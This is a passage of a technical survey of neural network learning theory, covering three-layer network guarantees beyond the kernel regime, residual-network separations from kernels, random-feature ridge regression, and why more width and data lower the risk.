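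The first large bracket is a small two-layer network, and the smooth function $\Phi_i$ takes its output as input. The second bracket is another small two-layer network, which multiplies the output of $\Phi_i$. If the second bracket is constant, the target is an ordinary three-layer network. The two-layer concept class has the same form, but its second factor must be linear in $x$.

The target $\cos(100u)\cdot e^{100v}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the input's components along two different directions, belongs to the new class with $\Phi(z)=z$. A product of two cosines does not need the new class, because $\cos a\cos b$ is half of $\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b)$, a sum of two ordinary neurons. A product of two exponentials is a single neuron, $e^{a+b}$. No such identity turns a cosine times an exponential into a finite sum of neurons that each depend on only one direction. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that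 the three-layer network can learn this target to within $\varepsilon$ using resources polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, and write that it is unclear how a two-layer network could.

"Polynomial" hides a very large constant here. With the suggested $C^*=10^4$, the width measure of $e^{100z}$ is more than $10^{434{,}000}$.

### The guarantee

For a function inside a function, the complexity measures have to be nested. Write

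$$\mathcal C=C_\varepsilon\big(\Phi,\ \sqrt{p_2}\,C_\varepsilon(\phi)\big)$$

for the width measure of the outer function after its input has been stretched by $\sqrt{p_2}$ times the width measure of the inner functions. If $\Phi(z)=z$, then $\mathcal C$ grows in proportion to the inner complexity, and if $\Phi(z)=z^2$, it grows as the square. Some compounding is unavoidable, because an inner function $\phi(z)=100z$ turns $\Phi(z)$ into the harder function $\Phi(100z)$.

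Choose a constant $\gamma$ of at most $\tfrac14$ and an error $\varepsilon_0$ of at most $\tfrac1{100}$. Once $m$ passes a threshold $M$, polynomial in $\mathcal C$, $1/\varepsilon_0$ and the size of the target, the algorithm returns a network with

$$R(f_{\text{trained}})\le(1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon_0\qquad\text{if}\qquad N\ge\tilde\Omega\left(\left(\frac{\mathcal C\;C_\varepsilon(\phi)\,\sqrt{p_2}\,p_1k^2}{\varepsilon_0}\right)^{2}\right),$$

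with probability at least 0.99. The number of samples depends on the width $m$ only through logarithms. The rest of the guarantee is somewhat weaker than in the two-layer case. If OPT is 0.12, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is $\tfrac14$, the bound on the risk is 0.16, where the two-layer theorem would give 0.13. A smaller $\gamma$ narrows the gap at the price of larger constants, and when some target fits the labels perfectly there is no gap.

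The sample requirement has changed more. In the two-layer theorem, the number of samples depended on the mild measure $C_s$, and only the width depended on the harsh measure $C_\varepsilon$. Here both depend on $C_\varepsilon$. For a target made of a single $\sin z$ neuron in each position, with $\Phi(z)=z$, the formula, taken literally, requires more than $10^{17{,}000}$ samples. Training time now also depends on width through the number of steps, which grows as an unspecified polynomial in $m$ while the step size shrinks polynomially. Each step also takes more arithmetic in a wider network.

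### Two updates that multiply each other

Strip the network down to one weight per layer, so that the output is the product of the two. If training changes the weights from $v_0$ and $w_0$ to $v_0+v$ and $w_0+w$, the new product is

$$(v_0+v)(w_0+w)=v_0w_0+v_0w+vw_0+vw .$$

The kernel regime keeps the two middle terms. Each contains only one update, so the output is linear in what SGD learns, and neither layer's training depends on what the other layer has learned. Allen-Zhu and colleagues build their theorem on the last term, in which one learned change multiplies another. For the full network, without offsets, that term is

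$$a^{\top}D_v(x)\,V'\,D_w(x)\,W'x ,$$

where $V'$ and $W'$ are the updates, $a$ holds the output weights, and $D_w(x)$ and $D_v(x)$ are diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that record which neurons are on at $x$. They describe this "quadratic approximation" as a second-order version of the neural tangent kernel, the name for the kernel that the linear terms define.

The term also explains the shape of the concept class. In the two-layer proof, the on/off patterns of many random neurons, suitably weighted, added up to any smooth function of one direction. Here the first layer's patterns and the product $V'D_wW'x$ supply the second bracket of the target. The second layer's patterns supply the first bracket, by a less obvious route. The input to a second-layer neuron starts as a random mixture of first-layer outputs, which contains no information about the target. But Allen-Zhu and colleagues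 prove that, for any smooth $\phi$ and any direction $w^*$, they can write this random input as

$$\rho\cdot\phi(\langle w^*,x\rangle)+\text{another random part}+\text{a small remainder},$$

where $\rho$ is a Gaussian number that does not depend on $x$ and is independent of the other random part. Whether the neuron is on is therefore slightly correlated with $\phi(\langle w^*,x\rangle)$, and by how much depends on $\rho$. That is all the two-layer construction needs, so a second use of it, with $\phi$ in the place of the raw input, builds $\Phi(\phi(\cdot))$. Width matters here because the construction averages over many neurons with different values of $\rho$.

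Training in this regime changes the network much more than in the two-layer theorem. The analysis allows about $m^{0.999}$ neurons in the second layer to flip, or about 986,000 for a width of a million. At that width, the flips can change the output by about $m^{0.499}$, or nearly a thousand, while the output is of order 1, so restoring the original activation patterns after training would leave a meaningless function.

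### A way down from every poor point

The loss is no longer convex in the weights, because the updates multiply each other, so SGD could in principle stop at a point where the loss is still high. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that SGD can avoid such points.

Because good solutions are plentiful in a wide network, there is a good pair of small updates $W^*$, $V^*$ near any point that training reaches, even after many neurons have flipped. Now compare two possible moves. The first adds $\sqrt\eta\,W^*$ and $\sqrt\eta\,V^*$ to the weights, with random signs, which on average adds $\eta f^*(x)$ to the output. The second shrinks the whole network slightly, which subtracts $\eta f(x)$. To first order, the two changes in the loss add up to

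$$\eta\,\ell'(f)\,(f^*-f)\le\eta\,\big[\ell(f^*)-\ell(f)\big],$$

by the convexity of the loss in the output. If the target does better than the current network, the right side is negative, so at least one of the two moves must lower the loss.

Suppose the target's output is 1 and the loss is $(f-1)^2/2$, where $f$ is the network's output. If the network currently outputs 0.2, adding the good update lowers the loss by $0.8\eta$, while shrinking raises it by $0.16\eta$. If the network outputs 3, the good update raises the loss by $2\eta$, but shrinking lowers it by $6\eta$.

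The first move has length of order $\sqrt\eta$ and changes the loss by order $\eta$ on average over the random signs. The first-order effects of a step and its mirror image cancel, so any average decrease must come from the loss surface curving downward. A point where only this move helps can therefore have zero gradient, but it is a saddle point rather than a local minimum. Earlier results show that SGD with a little added noise escapes saddle points. The argument works as long as the loss is clearly above $(1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{OPT}$, which is why the theorem includes the factor $1+\gamma$.

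### What the algorithm adds to SGD

The algorithm in the theorem is SGD with four additions.

Weight decay does the shrinking described in the argument above. It multiplies the network's output by a factor that starts at 1 and is multiplied by $1-\eta$ after every round of training. Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that a network easily learns new information during training but has trouble discarding false information, and that scaling the network down makes it forget.

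A regularizer adds a penalty to the loss. For $V$, the penalty is the usual sum of squared weights. For $W$, it is the sum of the fourth powers of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, which favors spreading the weights across many neurons. One neuron of length 1 and a hundred neurons of length 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but the fourth-power penalty is 1 for the single neuron and 0.01 for the hundred.

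The saddle argument needs meaningful curvature. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist. Ignoring the kinks would wrongly imply that every piecewise linear function is convex. The algorithm therefore adds random noise to the weights and works with the resulting smoothed loss.

The last addition is random signs. At every step the algorithm draws $+1$ or $-1$ for each first-layer neuron and multiplies the neuron's incoming update in $W'$ and its outgoing update in $V'$ by that sign. In the one-weight example, the kernel-like terms $v_0w$ and $vw_0$ each contain the sign once, so they average to zero. The product $vw$ contains the sign twice, so it is unchanged, because the sign's square is 1. Allen-Zhu and colleagues compare this with dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training.

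Removing the signs brings the algorithm closer to ordinary training. The theorem still holds, but it needs $M\,m^{3/2}$ samples, up to logarithms, so a network ten times wider needs about 32 times as much data. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that this can still be far below $m^2$, roughly the number of weights. That requires a width above $M^2$, the square of an already enormous threshold. They say they did not try hard to improve the exponent.

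A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Allen-Zhu and colleagues doubted that its sample bounds would be independent of width in practice. The bounds contain factors that grow with $m$, and these cancel only if the weights move less as the network gets wider, which the prescribed step sizes are meant to ensure. The reviewer trained three-layer networks with widths from 50 to 1,600, using a standard initialization instead of the theorem's and halving the learning rate each time the width doubled. The relevant norms fell by a factor of 2 at best while the width grew 32-fold. Allen-Zhu and colleagues replied with a plot showing that the norms did fall as width grew in their own setting, and the reviewer raised the score. The cancellation therefore seems to occur under the paper's scaling but to be weak under the usual one.

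### An experiment with four inputs

To see whether the third layer helps in practice, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained networks on inputs with four coordinates, drawn from a Gaussian and rescaled to length 1, and labels from

$$y=\big(\sin3x_1+\sin3x_2+\sin3x_3-2\big)^2\cos7x_4 .$$

This target has the form of the concept class, with a square as the outer function and a cosine as the second factor. The labels range from about $-25$ to 25, and always predicting the average label would give a mean squared error of about 30.

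The experiments compared two- and three-layer networks with trained hidden weights, the same networks with only the output layer trained, and the neural tangent kernel of the three-layer network at finite width. One sweep fixed 1,000 samples and varied the number of neurons per layer, and the other fixed 2,000 neurons per layer and varied the number of samples. Every run used batches of 50 samples for 800 passes through the data, and the learning rate was cut tenfold halfway through. The reported results use the learning rate and weight-decay strength that gave each method its best test result, chosen from a grid of 1, 2 and 5 times powers of ten.

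The three-layer network with trained hidden layers clearly outperformed the two-layer network and the kernel. Training only the output layer did much worse than training the hidden layers. The paper also cites the width sweep as support for the claim that extra neurons lower the test error. The other kernels tested did far worse still.

The comparison favors the three-layer network. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say they chose the constants 3 and 7 to best show the contrast between two and three layers. The three-layer network is also much larger at the same width. With 2,000 neurons per layer, it has 4,008,000 trainable weights, while the two-layer network has 8,000. Tuning on the test data helped all the methods, so the error rates are a little too low, but this probably doesn't affect the ranking much.

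The runs also used ordinary SGD with momentum and weight decay, without random signs or injected noise. A third layer still helped on such a target, which is some evidence that the additions are there for the proof. In a further run, replacing the fourth-power penalty on $W$ with ordinary weight decay made no real difference to the test error, and the weights were spread about as evenly across neurons, which suggests the same is true of the regularizer.

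A second target, $(\tanh8x_1+\tanh8x_2+\tanh8x_3-2)^2\tanh8x_4$, repeats the comparison with neurons that are almost step functions. The power series of $\tanh8x$ converges only for $|x|$ below about 0.2, so the theorem would cover this target only through a polynomial approximation. But both targets have the same overall form, so neither tests what a third layer does for functions outside the class.

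### A complexity measure for one kind of function

Applying the theorem to a dataset means writing a good target as a network of the required form and working out the complexity of each of its neurons. Gatmiry, Jegelka and Kelner (2022), in *Adaptive Generalization and Optimization of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, call this evaluation "rather involved" and object that the complexity measure suits only functions that a particular network describes. They also find it unclear whether the three-layer result implies the known kernel bounds. If it doesn't, the theorem's guarantee for some targets could be weaker than the one older theory gives for kernel methods, even though three-layer networks are the stronger method.

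Their own analysis keeps the product of two updates but changes how to measure complexity. A kernel fixes the features in advance. Gatmiry and colleagues consider a whole family of kernels, each the product of a fixed part and a part $G$ that the first layer can learn. The complexity of a function $f$, written $\|f\|_\zeta$, is its smallest norm under any kernel in the family. For a variant of SGD they prove that

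$$R(f_{\text{trained}})\le2R(f)+O\!\left(\varpi\,\frac{\|f\|_\zeta^2+B^2}{n}\right)$$

for every function $f$ at once, where $B$ bounds the labels, $n$ is the number of samples and $\varpi$ is a logarithmic factor. They can replace the 2 with any constant above 1, much like the $1+\gamma$ of the earlier theorem.

This norm is at most four times the norm under the neural tangent kernel, so the bound is at least as good as the kernel's up to constants and logarithms. A related version of the measure depends only on the training inputs and labels, so it doesn't require guessing a target network. Instead of using random signs, Gatmiry and colleagues' algorithm forces the second layer's updates to be perpendicular to the first layer's starting outputs on the training data, which removes one of the kernel-like terms. This requires the layer widths and the sizes of the starting weights to lie in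 particular ranges relative to one another. They give an explicit example in which the learned features beat the fixed ones, but they leave most of the family of kernels unexplored.

### A target that no kernel method can learn as cheaply

The three-layer theorem goes beyond the neural tangent kernel, but recursive kernels, which nest one kernel inside another, can more or less learn the same concept class, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) acknowledge in a footnote to *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* The theorem therefore does not explain why networks beat kernel methods in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Allen-Zhu and Li quote 96% test accuracy for a residual network, 77% for neural tangent kernels and 85% for random-feature kernels.

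They prove a gap for a small residual network, in which a shortcut carries the first layer's output past the second layer:

$$\text{out}(x)=A\big[\sigma(Wx+b_1)+\sigma\big(U\sigma(Wx+b_1)+b_2\big)\big].$$

The targets have a matching form, $H(x)=F(x)+\alpha\,G(F(x))$, where $F$ and $G$ are smooth two-layer networks and $\alpha$ is small. $F$ is simple and makes up most of the label, while $G(F)$ is a complicated correction. For any distribution of inputs, SGD reaches a population risk $\delta$ with about $C_F^2/\delta^2$ samples, as long as $\delta$ is above $(\alpha C_G)^4$. These bounds depend on $C_F$ and $C_G$, the separate complexities of $F$ and $G$, and not on the complexity of their composition, which can be vastly larger.

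In the example on which kernels fail, the input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $\pm1/\sqrt d$. $F$ selects $k$ secret coordinates and rescales them to $\pm1$, and $G$ multiplies them all together. Output $j$ is the $j$th rescaled coordinate plus $\alpha$ times the product of all $k$. With $d=1{,}000$, $k=4$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the network needs $d/\alpha^8$, or 256,000, samples to reduce the risk to about $\alpha^4$, or 0.06.

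A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of $N$ fixed functions, one for each training sample. There are 41 billion ways to choose four coordinates out of a thousand, and the resulting products are all uncorrelated with one another. However the kernel is designed, its $N$ functions can capture at most $N$ of these products in total. With 256,000 samples that is 0.0006% of them, so for nearly every choice of the secret coordinates the kernel method fails to learn the correction, which leaves a squared error of about $\alpha^2=0.25$ on each output. The network instead learns $F$ in its first layer, which is easy because $F$ is linear, and its second layer only has to multiply four numbers.

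Choosing a different kernel or fixed list of features does not solve the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear regression on $D$ features also fails, even when $D$ is as large as the square of the network's training time. A network with frozen hidden neurons is a special case, so in this example even that much width does not make up for the lack of feature learning. The residual network's width only has to exceed a polynomial threshold, and its advantage comes from depth and from training both layers.

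The risk in the theorem cannot go below about $\alpha^4$, however much data there is. The exponents also make the result look stronger than it is at realistic sizes. In the conference version, Allen-Zhu and Li give the example $\alpha=d^{-0.01}$, for which the network needs about $d^{1.08}$ samples while kernels fail even with about $d^2$. But the kernel's error in that version is at least $\alpha^2/4$, which exceeds $\alpha^4$ only if $\alpha$ is below $\tfrac12$, and that requires an input dimension $d$ above $2^{100}$.

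### Layers that correct each other

Allen-Zhu and Li stress that SGD must train both layers at the same time. If the first layer trained alone, it could end up with an error of order $\alpha$ in $F$ that the second layer might be unable to correct. Their follow-up paper, *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), describes the 2019 theorem as showing a weaker form of hierarchical learning, which applying a kernel method twice could also achieve. The lower bound still holds because it concerns a single kernel, but the earlier claim that joint training is crucial looks too strong.

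The follow-up proves that training a higher layer can also correct the features in the layer below. As the higher layer learns the complicated part of the label, the lower layer's error in $F$ shrinks from order $\alpha$ toward zero. With enough samples, the final error can then be as small as desired. The 2019 proof lacks this correction, which Allen-Zhu and Li call critical for going from three layers to any number. However, the follow-up's proof needs restrictive conditions. According to Gatmiry and colleagues, it assumes that neurons square their input and that a teacher network generates the labels.

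Training one layer at a time can also be enough if the target is suitable. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) studies targets that apply a polynomial of degree $q$ to a polynomial of degree $k$. The first stage of training learns the inner polynomial from about $d^k$ samples, and the second learns the outer one from a number of samples that does not depend on $d$. Each stage is a kernel method, but the two together are not, because the second uses features learned by the first. A single kernel needs about $d^{kq}$ samples. With $d=100$, $k=2$ and $q=3$, and ignoring constants, a single kernel needs $10^{12}$ samples and the two-stage method needs $10^4$.

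## Random-feature regression, where more features always lower the risk

The guarantees in the last two sections improve with width, but none of them proves that a wider network has a lower error than a narrower one. *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) proves this for random-feature networks, a simple kind of network in which training adjusts only the output layer. With a well-chosen penalty on large output weights, extra neurons lower the expected error for every target the network can learn anything about.

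### Ridge regression on frozen neurons

Draw $k$ weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_k$ at random and turn each input $x$ into $k$ numbers $g(w_i,x)$, the features. If $g(w,x)=\max\{\langle w,x\rangle,0\}$, the features are the outputs of $k$ ReLU neurons, and $k$ is what earlier sections called the width $m$. Random-feature ridge regression takes $n$ training samples and finds the output weights $a_i$ that minimize

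$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j-\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i\,g(w_i,x_j)\Big)^2+\delta k\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i^2 .$$

The second term is the ridge penalty. A large $\delta$ keeps the weights small, so the network fits the training data less closely. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the network fits the data as closely as it can, and if many choices of weights fit exactly, the solution approaches the one with the smallest norm. The labels are a target function $f^*(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

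Kernel ridge regression with the kernel $\hat K(x,x')=\frac1k\sum_i g(w_i,x)\,g(w_i,x')$ gives the same predictions. This kernel is random because the weights are random, and it converges to its average, $K$, as $k$ grows.

### Components and their learnability

The average kernel splits into components, $K(x,x')=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x')$, where the functions $\phi_i$ are uncorrelated over the data and each has a mean square of 1. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how strongly a typical random neuron contains each $\phi_i$. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the components are polynomials, and the simplest ones generally have the largest eigenvalues. The target is a sum of the same functions, $f^*=\sum_i v_i\phi_i$. The theory depends only on the eigenvalues, the coefficients $v_i$, and $n$, $k$, $\delta$ and $\sigma^2$.

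Two equations determine two numbers, $\kappa$ and $\gamma$:

$$n=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\gamma}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa},\qquad k=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\gamma}+\frac{k\kappa}{\gamma}.$$

Simon and colleagues call $L_i=\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\gamma)$, which lies between 0 and 1, the learnability of component $i$. Averaged over random training sets and random features, the trained network outputs $\sum_i L_i v_i\phi_i(x)$, so a component with a learnability of 0.8 appears at 80% of its true size. A component whose eigenvalue equals $\gamma$ appears at half its true size.

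The last term in each equation cannot be negative, so the learnabilities add up to at most $\min(n,k)$, and to exactly $\min(n,k)$ when there is no penalty. With 64 features, 256 samples and no penalty, they therefore add up to 64, and the kernel determines how this total is divided among the components.

The test error follows from the learnabilities. Write $z=\sum_i L_i$, $q=\sum_i L_i^2$ and $\rho=(k-z)/(k-q)$. After some rearrangement, Simon and colleagues' formula is

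$$\mathcal E=\frac{\sum_i(1-L_i)(1-\rho L_i)\,v_i^2+\sigma^2}{1-\big[(1-\rho)z+\rho q\big]/n}.$$

The numerator contains the part of the target that the network misses, plus the noise. The denominator is below 1 and increases the error, because the network also fits chance patterns in its training sample.

### Before and after the number of features reaches the number of samples

One of the test tasks has $\lambda_i=v_i^2=i^{-1.5}$ and noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the formula's values for this task with 256 samples and infinitely many components. Always predicting zero would give an error of 3.11, and no method can go below 0.5.

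| Features $k$ | Total learnability, no penalty | Test error, no penalty | Total learnability, best penalty | Test error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 1.29 | 34 | 1.11 |
| 256 | 256 | infinite | 64 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 1.23 | 89 | 0.89 |
| infinite | 256 | 0.98 | 107 | 0.86 |

Take the columns without a penalty first. Going from 64 to 256 features quadruples the total learnability, and the component that the network half learns moves from about the 27th to the 106th. The average prediction contains more of the target, which is what the richer-function explanation describes. (The error is nevertheless infinite at 256, for a reason that comes up below.)

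Going from 256 to 1,024 features adds nothing to the total, because there are still only 256 samples. Every learnability stays the same, and so does the average prediction. For $k>n$ and no penalty, the formula becomes

$$\mathcal E=\frac{n}{n-q}\Big[\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\Big]+\frac{n}{k-n}\Big[\sum_i(1-L_i)\,v_i^2+\sigma^2\Big],$$

and $k$ appears only in the factor $n/(k-n)$. The second term comes from having drawn one particular set of neurons. It adds 0.24 to the error at 1,024 features and 0.05 at 4,096. So without a penalty, neurons beyond the 256th do not make the learned function any richer on average. They make it less dependent on luck.

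The last two columns are less clear-cut because both effects of width are present at once. With the best penalty, total learnability keeps rising past 256 features. A network with less random error can use a weaker penalty, which lets it learn more of the target.

### The monotonicity theorem

Simon and colleagues' first theorem covers any list of eigenvalues and any target. If $n'\ge n$ and $k'\ge k$, then

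$$\min_{\delta}\,\mathcal E(n',k',\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\delta}\,\mathcal E(n,k,\delta).$$

The inequality is strict whenever $n'>n$ or $k'>k$, provided that the target and the features share at least one component ($\sum_i\lambda_iv_i^2>0$).

To prove this, we add features and raise the penalty $\delta$ just enough to keep $\gamma$ fixed. The learnabilities, $z$ and $q$ all stay the same, but $\rho$ moves closer to 1. That lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so the error falls. Tuning the penalty for the wider network can only help further. The argument for extra samples is similar. A larger $\delta$ can hold both $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ fixed, so that only the $n$ in the denominator changes. Proving that the decrease is strict also requires showing that an infinite penalty is never optimal when the target has a learnable part.

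Simon and colleagues interpret the theorem in terms of approximation, since the kernel of a finite network is a noisy copy of $K$ and more neurons make the copy more accurate. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) study another way to reduce this noise, averaging several networks with independently drawn neurons. Averaging ten networks divides the variance due to the random features by ten. They prove that, for a fixed total number of features, one large network with a tuned penalty still does better than several small ones. But when each network has more features than there are samples, splitting the features raises the error only slightly. To leading order, the error then depends only on the total, so ten networks with 10,000 features each do about as well as one with 100,000. This fits the table, where features past $n$ mostly average out noise.

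### How far the formula is proved

The theorem about the formula is rigorous, but Simon and colleagues did not derive the formula itself rigorously. They assume "Gaussian universality", which means that the error is the same as if the values $\phi_i(x)$, and the matching functions of the random weights, were independent Gaussian numbers. These values are uncorrelated by construction, but that is a much weaker property. For example, if $x_1$ is Gaussian, the components $x_1$ and $(x_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ are uncorrelated even though the first completely determines the second.

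Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) proved the conjecture in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*. In typical cases, the true error differs from the formula by a relative amount of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt k$, up to logarithms. With 10,000 samples and 10,000 features that is about 2%, ignoring constants, so if the formula predicts that extra features will lower the error by half a percent, the proof does not guarantee that the error falls at all. The proof also requires the components to satisfy a technical condition, which they acknowledge many nonlinear models do not meet. They expect a longer argument to cover standard cases such as inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

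Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study a target that depends on a single direction of the input, with the numbers of samples and features both growing as the square of the input dimension. They found that the Gaussian prediction of the test error is wrong in this case if either training or testing uses something other than squared error, such as the hinge loss or the fraction of misclassified examples. The prediction remains correct with squared error in both places, which is the setting of the monotonicity theorem. The evidence that more features lower the error of classifiers is therefore mostly numerical. Ruben and colleagues report that the classification error also fell steadily with more features and more samples in a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

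More features always lower the risk, but not always by much. Defilippis and colleagues calculate the smallest number of features needed for the risk to fall at the best possible rate as the data grows. For the task in the table, it is about $n^{2/3}$, or 10,000 features for a million samples, again ignoring constants. Beyond that, extra features improve only the constant factor.

How the features are sampled also matters. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) compares uniform sampling with another method for the same kernel, using between 16 and 1,024 features. The other method reached the full kernel's error with about 32 features, and its error stayed flat as more were added. Uniform sampling needed far more features, except on the easiest targets.

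### Experiments, and double descent as a badly set penalty

Simon and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic Gaussian data and on CIFAR-10 photographs, which they sorted into things people ride (airplanes, cars, horses, ships and trucks) and animals people don't ride (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs). For the photographs, they used random ReLU neurons to compute the features. They varied the numbers of samples and features from 10 to 10,000 and the penalty $\delta$ from 0.001 to 100, with 45 repetitions per setting. The measured training and test errors followed the formula closely in both tasks. With 256 samples and the best penalty, the test error fell steadily as features were added.

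With a small fixed penalty, the same experiments show double descent, with a spike in the test error where the number of features is close to 256. In the formula, $k=n$ without a penalty gives $z=n$ and $\rho=0$, so the denominator is zero. Intuitively, with 256 features, essentially one set of output weights fits all 256 noisy labels exactly, and those weights are usually enormous. With fewer features the network cannot fit all the noise, and with many more, many sets of weights fit exactly and training selects one with small weights. A spike also appears when the number of features is fixed at 256 and the number of samples varies, so with a badly chosen penalty, more data can increase the test error.

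A tuned penalty removes the spike because it penalizes large weights. In the table, it lowers the error at 256 features from infinity to 0.95. Even at a fixed penalty, the error of the average prediction never rises with $k$, so Simon and colleagues attribute every rise in the test error to variance. This attribution depends on what one averages over. In *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2020) average over the label noise only, and by their definition the bias also becomes infinite at the peak.

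The formula requires the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which nobody knows in advance. For CIFAR-10, Simon and colleagues estimated them from 30,000 images, so the match tests the theory but is not a forecast. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to a forecast for the infinite-feature limit. It shows that on image datasets, including ImageNet, the components are nearly the same as Hermite polynomials of the data's principal directions. The covariance of the raw images then gives the eigenvalues, and the labels are needed only to find how much of each polynomial the target contains.

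### When the best fit nearly memorizes the data

Since infinitely many features are best, the second half of *More Is Better* takes $k$ to infinity and studies how closely the model should fit its training data. It measures this with the fitting ratio, which is the training error divided by the test error. A ratio of zero means an exact fit, and the classical advice is to keep the ratio near 1.

The answer depends on how fast two lists of numbers shrink. Suppose that $\lambda_i=i^{-\alpha}$ and $v_i^2=i^{-\beta}$ for all large $i$. Simon and colleagues prove that the best fitting ratio is always below 1 for large $n$, and that it goes to zero exactly when

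$$\sigma_{\text{rel}}^2\le\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{rel}}^2$ is the noise variance divided by the test error that the model would have with no noise and no penalty. The right side is negative unless $\beta\ge\alpha$, so the target must be concentrated enough in the components that the kernel favors. With $\alpha=1.2$ and $\beta=1.5$ the limit is 1.25. The noise can then be larger than the noise-free error, and fitting every noisy label is still the best policy. In the table's task, $\alpha=\beta$ makes the limit zero while the relative noise is about 2.1, and the best training error for the infinite-feature model is about a third of the test error.

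Fitting this closely is necessary for the lowest test error in these tasks, whereas earlier work on "benign overfitting" had shown only that it could be harmless. If $\alpha=1.5$ and the best ratio of training error to test error is zero, a model whose training error is half its test error has a test error at least 5.6% above the best one, and more data does not close the gap.

Simon and colleagues assume that the noise shrinks as the dataset grows, in proportion to the signal the model has yet to learn, but real label noise does not shrink with more data. They argue that with fixed noise and unlimited data, the noise eventually far exceeds the remaining signal, and the theory then describes training on pure noise, where the best model fits as little as possible. They want a theory of real experiments, which have a finite dataset and a finite ratio of noise to unlearned signal. This is reasonable,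 but the advice can reverse as data accumulate. With fixed noise, $\alpha=1.2$ and $\beta=1.5$, a hundred times more data multiplies this ratio by ten, so a ratio that starts at 0.5 ends at 5, well past the limit of 1.25.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Simon and colleagues ran kernel regression with the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Test error was lowest when training error was close to zero. Adding label noise raised the optimal fitting ratio, as the theory predicts. Two exponents measured on each dataset were enough to reproduce the shape of the curves, though each curve needed one constant to set its height.

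### Deeper networks with frozen layers

The monotonicity theorem requires only that the features be drawn independently from the same distribution. The last hidden layer of a deep network meets this condition if the earlier layers are frozen, so widening that layer lowers the risk however deep the network is. Widening an earlier layer changes the distribution, and the theorem does not cover that case.

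Several later works analyze deep frozen networks. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) derives the test error of ridge regression on $L$ random layers when a network of the same architecture produces the labels. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024) allows the random weights in a layer to be correlated, in a way that can depend on earlier layers. This is a step toward trained networks, whose weights are not independent. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) holds the training set fixed, averages over the frozen weights and calculates finite-width corrections to the average kernel's predictions.

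### When the hidden neurons train too

Part of this account still applies when networks learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained ordinary networks in the feature-learning regime on images from CIFAR-5m, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, and the networks learned the Hermite polynomials in the order kernel theory predicts. A finite network can also still be viewed as a noisy copy of an infinite one, but with a different limit, which a later section describes.

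Outside random-feature regression, more width does not always lower the risk. Ba and colleagues trained only the hidden layer of a two-layer network, without a penalty, on a linear target. For the two kinds of starting weights they analyzed, the double-descent peak disappeared and the risk did not depend on width. Because extra neurons add little when the target is linear, this result is better evidence about the peak than about width in general. In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, Pleiss (2021) argued that width can hurt because very wide networks with a penalty on their weights adapt less to the data. Depending on the dataset, the networks needed up to 500 to 1,000 hidden units, and further width made them worse.

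*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account for networks whose neurons square their input. Such a network with $p$ neurons computes a quadratic function whose matrix has rank at most $p$. Limiting the width therefore also regularizes the network, because a narrow network can keep only the few strongest directions of the target. Suppose there are 400 inputs and 40,000 samples, the penalty is weak, and the target's $i$-th strongest direction has strength $i^{-1.25}$. Ignoring constants, the error falls until the network has about six neurons, then rises in proportion to the width until about a hundred. A well-chosen penalty removes the harm from extra width, at least in how the error scales, and choosing the best width works equally well. The derivation is heuristic, but it agrees closely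 with simulations.

Even for frozen networks, the theorem guarantees only that the error falls toward the average kernel's error, which can be high, as it is for the target with four secret coordinates in the previous section.

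## Polynomials and a single ReLU neuron as tests of fixed features

The monotonicity theorem guarantees that more frozen neurons lower the error, but it does not show which targets a network of a given width can fit. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) answers this almost completely for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. A frozen network fits polynomials one degree at a time, and each further degree takes about $d$ times as many neurons, where $d$ is the input dimension.

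### One degree at a time

In their setting the inputs have length $\sqrt d$, the hidden weights are random directions of length 1, and the data are unlimited, so only approximation error remains. Suppose the width $m$ lies between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, clear of both ends by a small power of $d$. Then for any fixed target, when $d$ is large,

$$\min_{a}\;\mathbb E\Big(f^*(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)\Big)^2\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big(f^*_{>\ell}(x)\big)^2 ,$$

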